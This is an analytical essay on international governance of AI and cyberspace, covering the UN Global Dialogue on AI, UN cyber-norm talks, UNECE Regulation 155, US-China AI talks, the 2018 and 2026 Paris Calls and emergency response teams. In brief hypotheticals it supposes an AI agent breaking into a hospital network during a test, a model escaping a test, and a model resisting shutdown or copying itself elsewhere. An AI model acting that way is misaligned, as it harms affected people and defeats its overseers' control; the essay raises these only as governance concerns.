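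Civil society groups were less satisfied. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions welcomed the session as a start but complained that they had few chances to engage directly with governments. They asked the organisers to help people from poorer countries get visas, to confirm speakers properly, and to announce changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. These administrative details matter because they determine who gets to speak at a meeting that produces only discussion.

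### The summary and the second session

Tammsaar had said that Geneva should spark "AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online, a reference to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter. The result was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs published on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity
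- persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation
- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of AI's life cycle
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone

None of these requires developers to do anything, and few governments would object to them. A co-chair of one discussion recalled, in a United Nations transcript, that António Guterres had stressed at the session the need for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. An agreement on those would have been much more specific. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

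Participants were divided even on human rights. EJIL: Talk! found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, but the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights. National statements also included very little about where states might work to stop AI from threatening peace or security. EJIL: Talk! considers access to the technology the theme most likely to produce commitments.

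The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. They have a harder task than their predecessors. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold intergovernmental consultations to agree "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Everyone may contribute ideas, but governments will settle the text, so the Dialogue becomes more multilateral when it has to reach agreement. Its future is uncertain because its current mandate covers only this one further session.

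### AI summits and rival groups

Governments have also met at a series of AI summits outside the UN. The host of each summit chooses the guests and the theme, and the emphasis has changed considerably. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and gave more attention to investment and public benefit. The United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in the series to be held in a developing country, and development was a central theme.

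A small summit can move quickly and persuade individual companies to make specific promises, but the next host can drop the subject. The UN process has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the Dialogue's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard for countries to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept.

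By mid-2026 the United States and China were also each gathering partners, though neither group was mainly about limiting dangerous AI. Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, grew to 24 signatories at a meeting in Washington in June. In July, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing presents as a way to help countries build their own AI capacity.

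Experts at a Brookings meeting that month doubted that either group offered much yet. Several asked what Pax Silica would provide without a public roadmap. Speakers described the Chinese organisation as largely for show, with no Western members and few African ones. Some worried that the two groups together would push other countries to choose sides.

The United States played only a small part in Geneva. Brookings reports that it attended at working level, while Aneja and Gupta describe it as absent or at most peripheral. The United States loses little by staying away, because the Dialogue controls nothing American companies need and Washington can deal with China directly.

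### Is talk without decisions worth the effort?

Supporters of the Dialogue value the access it gives to countries with no leading AI companies. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, López said that many states had been eager to "finally have a say". More than one participant in the Brookings meeting saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of poorer countries to shape global AI governance. The Dialogue is also easy to join because it cannot bind anyone, which helps to explain how it attracted 163 delegations. Talks without negotiation can also have lasting results, as with the 2005 working group, whose definition of internet governance is still in use two decades later.

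Aneja and Gupta accept that the Dialogue has widened participation, but they doubt that AI governance needs more discussion. Researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms that delegates discussed, and the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. They also object to the assumption that more access to AI is always good for poorer countries, because it distracts from who profits. In their view, the discussions seldom identified the companies and governments responsible for particular harms.

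The history of the internet partly supports this criticism. The US government kept its role in the root zone for 11 years after the Tunis bargain, and the IGF had no vote on the terms of the eventual handover. The forum may have helped people from different countries and professions understand one another, which would have made the handover easier to negotiate, but this is hard to prove.

Progress on internet access is also hard to attribute to dialogue. According to the General Assembly, the share of the world's population online rose from just over 15 per cent in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025. The gap between countries is still wide, with 94 per cent of people online in high-income countries and 23 per cent in low-income ones. Cheap mobile phones and private investment in networks probably account for far more of the increase than any meeting does. Something similar may be happening in AI.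 It was suggested at the Brookings meeting that China had helped other countries build capacity more by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments.

Meetings also take time, which small governments and poorly funded campaign groups have least of. Between 6 and 20 July 2026, an official who followed AI policy could have attended the Dialogue, two other UN events in Geneva and the Shanghai conference. The General Assembly has recognised that many developing countries lack the money and technical staff to participate fully in such processes. Each new forum gives them another chance to speak, but richer countries and large companies can more easily attend them all.

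The IGF did not need to make decisions because other bodies were already making them. ICANN managed the root of the domain name system and engineers wrote the standards, so the internet kept working whether or not the forum's participants agreed. The Dialogue has no equivalent bodies to rely on. If it produces only discussion, decisions about the most capable models will stay with their developers and the few governments that can regulate them.

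Aneja and Gupta therefore want the Dialogue to produce tools that regulators and campaigners can use, such as disclosure requirements, purchasing standards and systems for reporting incidents. This seems the most promising use of a body with no power of its own. New York and California have already coordinated on how to define an AI incident, and a definition agreed at the UN could help other governments do the same. Regulators could then write that definition into binding rules without waiting for the United States and China to agree on a treaty.

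## UN negotiations on state behaviour in cyberspace

In 1998, Russia submitted a draft resolution on information security to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Governments have since discussed at the UN what they may do to one another through the internet. Kleinwächter (2021), in *Cybersecurity, Internet Governance, and the Multistakeholder Approach*, writes that the committee treated cybersecurity as a matter for governments alone, although companies and engineers ran most of the network.

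Russia has long wanted a treaty. NAIIS, a Russian association that follows the talks, argues in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) that the talks' most important purpose is to move towards binding obligations. The United States and European governments reply that existing international law applies, and that states should first do what they have promised. They also fear that governments would use a treaty on "information" to justify censorship. A ban on malicious code would also be very hard to verify, because code is easy to hide and defenders use many of the same tools as attackers.

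### Expert groups and voluntary norms

From 2004 the General Assembly gave the work to a series of six Groups of Governmental Experts. Each had members from 15 to 25 countries, met without companies or civil society, and needed consensus to issue a report. The first group failed to agree on one. interface's *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity* recounts that governments affirmed in 2013 that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace, and in 2015 agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Three of these are:

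- A state should not knowingly carry out or support a digital attack that breaks international law and deliberately damages critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.
- A state should not harm another country's emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with digital break-ins, or use its own teams to attack others.
- A state should respond to appropriate requests for help from a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack.

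The eleven norms leave a lot of room for interpretation, and none of them bans spying. The first norm depends on what international law forbids, which governments dispute, and critical infrastructure has no universal definition.

The next expert group tried to agree on how international law applies to cyberspace, but failed in June 2017. Western experts wanted the report to confirm that states have a right of self-defence against cyberattacks, that the laws of war apply, and that a victim may take countermeasures. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. Cuba's expert objected that such a text would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and legitimise punishment by individual states. The American expert, Michele Markoff, concluded that the governments refusing to confirm these rules believed they could act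 without limits. Much of the dispute was therefore about penalties, since countermeasures are one of the few available to a victim under international law and favour countries strong enough to use them.

### Two tracks, then one

In 2018, the United States preferred to continue the talks in a small expert group, while Russia wanted a working group open to every UN member, according to Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won't Fix AI's Global Governance Gaps*. The General Assembly approved both, which split the talks. The same year, France launched the Paris Call, a declaration that companies and civil society could sign alongside states.

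Russia's working group was more open to outsiders than the expert groups. People from companies and civil society could attend its first session in September 2019, though they had no right to speak in the formal meetings. They had fifteen minutes to raise issues before each session officially began, and could hand out printed material. In December they discussed the issues with governments on an equal footing at an informal meeting, which Kleinwächter calls the first of its kind at the UN on cyberthreats and international security.

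Both tracks reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the norms. A second working group, chaired by Singapore, met until 2025. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the group's work much harder. A South Korean representative at the talks in 2021 and 2022 recalls in the Stanford FSI article that many delegates were more interested in opposing their rivals' proposals than in finding common ground. Delegates found it difficult to agree even on administrative annual reports.

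The group still produced some practical results, including a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about an incident. It couldn't agree on a checklist for putting the norms into practice. In July 2025 it did agree to replace the temporary groups with a permanent body, which avoided a return to two competing sets of talks.

### The Global Mechanism

The new body, known as the Global Mechanism, works in five-year cycles, with a plenary session in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. Two informal groups, one on specific security challenges and one on building countries' capacity, discuss issues in more detail and can make recommendations to the plenary. Member states make decisions by consensus, and Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes* notes that the results are not binding.

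The first substantive session took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, chaired by Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who had co-chaired the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva two weeks earlier. Delegates adopted an agenda only on the opening day, having failed to do so at a preparatory meeting in March, where Russia also disputed how López had been nominated. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that states also disagreed over how to choose the leaders of the informal groups. The EU, the United States and Australia supported López's plan to choose them herself, while Russia, Iran, China and Belarus wanted states to agree on them by consensus. López went ahead and appointed officials from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands. Their groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December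 2026.

EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) points out a drawback of making the UN body permanent. The earlier groups had to agree on a text before their mandates expired, and this deadline helped to produce results. The new body has none, and any state can still block a decision. Governments also remain divided over whether to create new binding rules or carry out the existing ones.

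### How one government can keep an organisation out

Companies, charities and universities need accreditation to attend the plenary sessions, and a single government can block it. In 2026 they could apply from 7 to 30 April. The UN secretariat sent the applications to all member states and treated each application as approved unless a state objected in writing by 20 May.

Under the rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a state that objects to an organisation's participation must inform the chair but need not give a reason. The chair may then hold consultations for up to three months. Governments can overturn an objection only by consensus, so the objecting state can block this. Organisations admitted to the talks have a consultative role. They may speak at sessions set aside for them, and after governments at other times if the chair allows it, but only states negotiate and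 decide.

Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied in 2026, and that Russia alone objected to 43. Both work with organisations that were blocked. The EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) gives lower figures of 43 rejections among 70 applicants, which is still a majority. The EU's main research institute on security policy was among those rejected.

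A transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) records Russia defending its objections to outside organisations on the opening day. Its delegate said that the agreed rules give every state the right to object and require outside participants to be objective and avoid politicising the talks. Russia accused the organisations it rejected of blaming states for cyberattacks without foundation or spreading propaganda to damage countries' reputations. The delegate also complained that other governments had blocked Russian organisations.

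One of these was Positive Technologies, a Russian security company that the EU's members had rejected. Estonia explained that the company had links to the FSB, Russia's security service, and that its parent group was under EU sanctions. Estonia stressed that the EU had published its reasons, and argued that criticism of a state is not propaganda and that governments can rebut criticism without excluding the critics.

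More than 30 organisations and experts, including Microsoft and an international association of incident response teams, argued in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026) that objections on this scale had turned a safeguard into a general bar. Kiribati told the session that it depended on outside experts because it had few of its own, and New Zealand said the exclusions denied smaller states useful knowledge.

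Russia is right that states agreed to this procedure, but they also agreed to use it "judiciously", and the 43 organisations cannot answer a general accusation made against all of them. Poland denied that the accusation applied to a law centre at the University of Łódź, one of those blocked. Private researchers also do much of the work of identifying who carried out an attack, so a government that excludes organisations for naming attackers removes some of the people best able to tell delegates whether states are keeping the norms.

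López consulted the eight governments that had objected, but none changed its position. The dispute then moved to the informal groups. Canada, Britain and others said that a veto over plenary access did not apply to these groups, while China and Iran wanted the same rules everywhere. China argued that the groups would otherwise become little more than workshops, and that governments would have less confidence in their results.

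UN talks on security can be more open than the cyber talks, where any single government can block access. Kleinwächter notes that campaigners have had speaking rights in UN talks on autonomous weapons.

### What the norms changed

The UN has no inspectors to check whether states keep the norms and no body to rule on suspected violations. Governments may describe what they have done to implement the norms, but these accounts are self-reported. Evidence on attacks comes from victims, security companies and intelligence agencies, and attacks that states decided against leave no record. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how often the norms have restrained a government.

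The known cases are discouraging. In December 2015, about six months after the experts agreed on the norms, hackers cut off electricity to some 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors did not charge Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks until October 2020. Russia has denied responsibility, and the officers are unlikely to stand trial while they remain in Russia. Researchers and journalists widely attribute an earlier attack to the United States and Israel. It used Stuxnet, malware that came to light in 2010, to damage Iranian nuclear equipment. Neither country has officially acknowledged responsibility.

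Public attribution, in which a government names the state it holds responsible for an attack, is the closest substitute for inspection. It is slow and often relies on intelligence that the accuser won't publish, so other countries may have to take the accusation on trust. Any penalty has to come from individual governments or groups such as the EU, which imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks in 2020. Sanctions can inconvenience the people and companies named, but they do little harm to a large state compared with what it can gain from a successful operation.

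A deal outside the UN offers somewhat better evidence of restraint. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberspace to help its companies. The security company FireEye later found that intrusions by groups it linked to China had fallen sharply. However, the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement and shortly after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. In 2018, American officials accused China of breaking the agreement. The threat of charges and sanctions may have reduced intrusions more than the agreement did, although Chinese military reforms and a move to stealthier methods could also explain part of the fall.

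The UN norms may still be useful in less visible ways. Victims can cite them as an agreed standard, even against a government that denies the attack. According to interface, the talks have also helped states work out national positions and prompted some changes in domestic policy. Civil society groups help to apply the norms too. APC (2026), an international network of such groups, describes writing guidance for governments to use in their national cybersecurity strategies. These benefits mostly reach countries that want to comply and need help, and do little about a government that attacks on purpose.

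### Regulation 155 and the cybersecurity of cars

Another part of the UN agreed on a binding cybersecurity rule in about two years. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, began discussing the subject in 2018 and approved Regulation 155 in 2020. Stanford FSI describes the regulation as the first international regulatory framework for vehicle cybersecurity.

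The regulation works through the approvals that carmakers already need. A manufacturer must show that it manages the risk of cyberattack from a vehicle's design until after its sale, and that it has assessed and reduced the risks to each new type of vehicle. If the approval authority isn't satisfied, the manufacturer cannot sell that type in countries that require the regulation. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, so one approval gives access to many markets.

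Stanford FSI emphasises that Japan and South Korea adopted UN Regulation 155 although neither belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe. Both had joined the underlying vehicle agreement years earlier, which makes their adoption a little less surprising. The regulation has also had influence beyond that agreement. China, which has not joined it, issued a mandatory standard on the same subject in 2024. That year the UN forum also extended Regulation 155 to scooters and motorcycles.

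Regulation 155 was easier to agree on because it binds manufacturers rather than armies or spies. Manufacturers benefit from having one standard instead of dozens and lose sales if they ignore it. Governments also had an existing system for testing and approving cars, so they didn't have to create an inspectorate or trust a rival's promises.

The Stanford FSI article concludes that governments should add AI to their existing rules for particular industries before they try to build a single framework. This is sensible for AI in cars, aircraft or medical equipment, where a regulator can keep an unsafe product off the market. It would do much less about a general-purpose model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, or one that an intelligence agency uses to break into foreign networks, because neither needs a product regulator's approval.

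### The United States and China on AI

The United States and China, the two governments with the most influence over advanced AI, have begun to talk directly about its dangers. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

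Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

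These statements are even less definite than the 2015 norms, which both governments at least accepted in a single text. A promise of human control is also very hard to verify. The same software can recommend a target to an officer or choose one by itself, and a foreign inspector would need access to secret military systems to know which it does. Even then, an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would technically be involved. If each side believes faster decisions would give it an advantage, both have a reason to loosen human control in secret, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

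An incident channel is easier to keep going because both countries can benefit from using it. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test that goes wrong. Washington would want to explain quickly that this was an accident, and Beijing would want to know that before deciding how to respond. The company would probably find out before the US government did, so the channel would work much better if developers had to report such incidents immediately.

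Experience with cyberattacks suggests that a direct line between governments can't resolve a dispute. The United States and Russia set up direct lines for cyber incidents in 2013, and the Obama administration used one in 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The line delivered the warning, but it didn't settle the dispute or give Russia a new reason to comply. If the United States claimed that a real attack was an accident, China could also doubt the claim and would need evidence from the company involved to check it.

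On security, rivalry over AI therefore resembles the UN cyber talks much more than the running of the domain name system, where neither country gains by breaking away. AI is also already part of the cyber conflict. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) reports that delegates in July said AI can find software flaws automatically, speed up attacks and let less skilled attackers take part.

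Limits on training the most capable AI models might be easier to verify than the norms on cyberattacks. A state can prepare a cyberattack with a small team and ordinary computers, but training these models requires large data centres, where inspectors might be able to check compliance without having to judge a government's intentions. A limit on how armies or spies use a finished model would be about as hard to verify as those norms.

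## The Paris Calls of 2018 and 2026

President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace on 12 November 2018 as a quicker route than the UN talks. It was a short declaration that states, companies and civil society could sign. A single state can block a text at the UN, but a government that disliked the Paris Call could only refuse to sign it. Macron used the same method, and nearly the same name, for advanced AI in November 2026.

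### Nine principles for cyberspace

In the 2018 text, which the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs published, signatories reaffirm that international law applies to what states do online and that people have the same rights there as offline. They then declare their "willingness to work together" on nine aims:

1. prevent and recover from malicious cyber activities that threaten serious harm to people or critical infrastructure
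2. prevent deliberate, substantial damage to the "public core" of the internet, such as the domain name system
3. become better at preventing foreign interference in elections through malicious cyber activities
4. prevent the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property for commercial advantage
5. develop ways to stop malicious software and techniques from spreading
6. strengthen the security of digital products and services throughout their lifecycle and supply chain
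7. support better "cyber hygiene", meaning basic precautions such as installing updates
8. take steps to stop companies and other non-state actors from "hacking back" at their attackers
9. promote international norms of responsible behaviour, along with measures to build confidence between states

Most of these principles call for effort rather than a particular result, which makes it hard to show that a signatory has broken one. The principle on trade secrets does not cover other kinds of spying, and a government could sign on to all nine principles and still keep its military hackers.

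Even the principle against hacking back needed a definition, because a company under attack has to be free to defend its own network. The Paris Call's *Advancing International Cyber Norms* (2021) reports that participants in a working group on norms favoured a narrow definition, which covers unauthorised access to a computer, after an attack, to steal data or harm the attacker.

Early supporters included the EU's member states, Japan, Mexico and South Korea, along with 150 companies and 60 civil society organisations, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). The total later passed 1,200. The Paris Peace Forum's *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* lists 80 states, more than 700 companies and more than 380 civil society organisations among the supporters. The United States did not join until November 2021, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced its support and the EU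 joined as a body. Joining required little of the United States, since it had already renounced commercial theft in its 2015 deal with China.

Russia and China did not join, although Western governments accuse them of cyberattacks more often than almost anyone else. Their companies could still take part. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, for example, co-chaired a working group with an association of large French organisations, according to a press release on Zawya.

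### What the working groups produced

France's foreign ministry announced six working groups in November 2020. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2021), an alliance of technology companies, lists their tasks: recruit more supporters, involve emerging countries, support wider participation in UN negotiations, advance norms, build an index of stability in cyberspace, and give supporters practical tools.

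The groups mostly produced guidance. Kaspersky's group wrote about securing the supply chains behind digital products, and the Tech Accord led a report on including companies and civil society in UN cyber talks. Microsoft, the Finnish security company F-Secure and the University of Florence ran the group on norms, which held workshops throughout 2021. Its participants complained that existing norms were "fuzzy" and that the operators of critical infrastructure often didn't know them.

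It is much harder to say whether signatories changed their conduct. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Building a Cyberstability Index* reports that the group working on the index devised a method for measuring how far laws, norms and technical measures make cyberspace more stable, but lacked accessible data. The norms group suggested that states might submit to peer review and rate one another's compliance. Without such a check, a supporter's own account is often the only evidence. Signatories also probably already agreed with the principles, so good behaviour afterwards would prove little about the Call's effect.

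Some supporters thought the initiative needed more structure. The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* recommended concrete goals for each working group, a central liaison hub and more outreach to Africa and Asia. These changes would have made the Call better organised, but would not have made anyone responsible for monitoring its members.

### The declaration on AI

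Macron hosted the AI meeting on 9 November 2026, the opening day of that year's Paris Peace Forum. Around 50 people took part, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The resulting declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks. These risks include help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over the AI.

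The first signatories, listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), were:

- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Domyn and Synthesia
- **Civil society:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri

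The declaration remained open to others. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but no longer listed Sakana AI. The wording also varied between governments, in a way that treaty negotiators might spend weeks resolving. The French and Dutch versions include verification among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results", while the Canadian version omits it.

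The developers' firmest commitment is to install "fail-safe mechanisms" that let them restrict, pause or shut down a model, including during training and internal use. Rules that apply only when a product goes on sale wouldn't cover either stage. However, the declaration doesn't say when a developer must use the mechanism. It also covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes downloaded copies of open models, such as those distributed by Hugging Face, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs.

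An outside tester with enough access could watch a company switch off a model. It would be harder to show that the shutdown mechanism would work on a model that was trying to avoid it or had copied itself to another company's computers.

Developers give themselves more freedom on outside testing. They agree to support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing practices. A company that gives testers a few days with a finished model could therefore continue doing so. Signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository, which would make companies easier to compare. The declaration does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive.

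Another clause promises "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This could be demanding if the standards are strict. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and the US government has not signed the declaration, so it has not promised to set any standards.

Signatories only "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify serious incidents and of sharing timely information about cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. Companies could share this information with governments or with one another. The declaration sets no deadline for an alert and does not specify who should receive it. A developer that discovered its model had escaped from a test could wait a month to tell anyone without clearly breaking the Call. Signatories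 will explore whether a new mechanism would help.

### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2018: cyberspace | 2026: advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | International law and the UN's voluntary norms | Earlier voluntary AI commitments and national safety standards |
| Main dangers | Malicious cyber activity by states and others | Misuse of AI and loss of control over it |
| Safety of products | Strengthen security throughout a product's lifecycle | Comply with national safety standards throughout a model's lifecycle |
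| Restraint on companies | Take steps to stop hacking back | Build in ways to shut down models |
| Outside testing | No provision | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Warnings | Encourage responsible disclosure of software flaws | Recognise the value of sharing information on serious incidents |
| Dangerous tools | Develop ways to stop malicious software from spreading | Acknowledge the risk of people removing a model's safeguards |
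| Legal responsibility | No provision on liability | Recognise the need to clarify liability for large-scale damage |
| Whistleblowers | No provision | Governments offer secure, confidential channels |
| Next meeting | Paris and Berlin in 2019 | No date |

The 2018 principles on elections and trade secrets have no counterpart in the AI text. The AI text includes more about what companies should do, and many of those companies build AI systems. In 2018, the people whose behaviour most needed to change were military hackers and criminals, who did not intend to sign. An AI developer's signature matters more because the developer can do much of what it has promised by changing its own procedures.

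This advantage depends on who signs. Stanciuc reports that Google, Meta and China did not sign the declaration, and neither did the United States, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Facebook, as Meta was then called, had backed the 2018 Call. Both companies have since made separate safety promises to the White House, so their absence from the declaration doesn't mean they reject all commitments. The United States also stayed out of the 2018 Call at first and joined under the next president, which could happen again.

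### Lessons from cyber policy

The Paris Peace Forum had already considered what AI governance could learn from cyber policy. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) argues that cyber policy is a closer comparison for AI than aviation or nuclear power, because cyber technology, like AI, changes quickly. The report drew on workshops and a survey of 50 people in 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America. Microsoft and two security companies helped fund it.

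Rice and Lindsey Curtet credit cyber diplomacy with building some trust, establishing that international law applies to cyberspace, giving companies and civil society a larger role, and producing useful cooperation in small, specialised groups. They also say that negotiations are slow, governments struggle to decide which threats matter most, standards overlap or conflict, and enforcement is poor. They recommend adapting existing cybersecurity rules before writing new ones and favour mandatory reporting.

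The 2026 Call deals with some of these problems better than others. Its signatories agreed on a text quickly and plan to build on existing frameworks, but they did not make incident reporting mandatory or create any means of enforcement.

The cyber comparison also covers only part of the subject. Rice and Lindsey Curtet wrote about people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, and set aside AI malfunctions. Experience with hackers helps more with tracing misuse than with shutting down a model that behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Rice and Lindsey Curtet also observe that governments find it easier to discuss how people use a technology than to control innovation. The promises on training and internal use involve controlling innovation, which is the harder of the two.

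### Do broad charters lead anywhere?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complains that the 2026 Call is too weak to constrain companies. Stanciuc points out that the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits, which would specify in advance which test results every company must act on. For example, independent tests might show that two developers' models could each help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The Call would encourage both developers to run comparable tests and publish what they safely can, but one could still release its model while the other withheld its own. The cautious developer would then lose customers, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

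CeSIA isn't opposed to cooperation of this kind. It leads a project on AI-enabled cyber threats with the Paris Peace Forum (2026), whose organisers say it builds on the spirit of the 2018 Call. Common limits also require common tests, because developers cannot respect the same threshold if they measure danger differently. The criticism is therefore strongest if the signatories agree on tests but don't go on to set limits.

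Defenders of broad charters see them as preparation for law, because a charter gives governments agreed wording and makes it embarrassing for signatories to refuse later. The Paris Call group on norms argued in 2021 that a voluntary norm is still a political commitment, so it is fair to hold a country to account for violating it. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027. That would give the Paris text a route to a larger group of governments.

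The record of the 2018 Call only weakly supports this defence. In 2024 the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to maintain the security of connected products for years after they sell them. This requirement closely resembles the Call's principle on security throughout a product's lifecycle. But European legislation on connected products was already in preparation by 2021, and the EU would probably have passed it without the Call.

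A charter can also delay legislation if companies cite their signatures as proof that they need no regulation. Whether they support binding versions of their own promises is a good test of their intentions. Governments could start by requiring shutdown mechanisms, which developers have accepted with few qualifications, and then add a deadline for reporting incidents, which the Call lacks.

### The Dumfries House Principles

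Another charter, the ten Dumfries House Principles on AI, followed less than a month later, on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) explains that the principles are meant to frame human values and limits, not to prescribe a regulatory system. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they call for human accountability, a fair distribution of AI's benefits and burdens, and technology that is "safe, honest and transparent by design".

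According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the signatories include Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Neither Google nor Nvidia had signed in Paris. The royal invitation may have helped, but the principles are also much less specific than the Paris Call. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, praised the principles for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values.

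Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) notes that the ten principles carry no penalties, but that people could later quote them back at the companies. That would work best for principles precise enough that a company could clearly break them. One of the ten is that prudence at the frontier is common sense, but a company could release almost any model and still call its decision prudent.

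## Emergency response teams and the reporting of software flaws

Engineers do most of the daily work of defending the internet, outside UN meetings and charters, and they warn one another about attacks even when their employers compete. This cooperation grew out of an emergency on the evening of 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The worm copied itself onto the same machines so many times that they became too slow to use. Engineers soon worked out how to stop it, but many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves and couldn't receive the instructions.

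Carnegie Mellon University created the first computer emergency response team that same month, at the direction of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A response team collects reports of attacks and flaws, works out what is wrong and tells the people who can fix it, but it usually cannot make them act. The US Department of Energy formed its own team in February 1989, and other governments, universities and companies followed. In 1990 the teams founded a global association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), to help them reach one another quickly.

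FIRST depends on trust, because a careless member could leak a warning to attackers. Existing members vet applicants. Teams label their warnings with a colour code called the Traffic Light Protocol. Recipients may not pass on a warning marked red, but anyone may publish one marked clear. A team that ignores the labels will probably receive fewer warnings. Politics has also affected membership. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

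### From discovery to patch

Engineers also need to know when they are discussing the same flaw. In the 1990s, security companies often used different names for the same flaw, so in 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, started a common catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). It gives each publicly known flaw a number. Hundreds of organisations, including most large software companies, now assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products. Numbering flaws is a coordination game, since a private numbering system is of little use if nobody else follows it.

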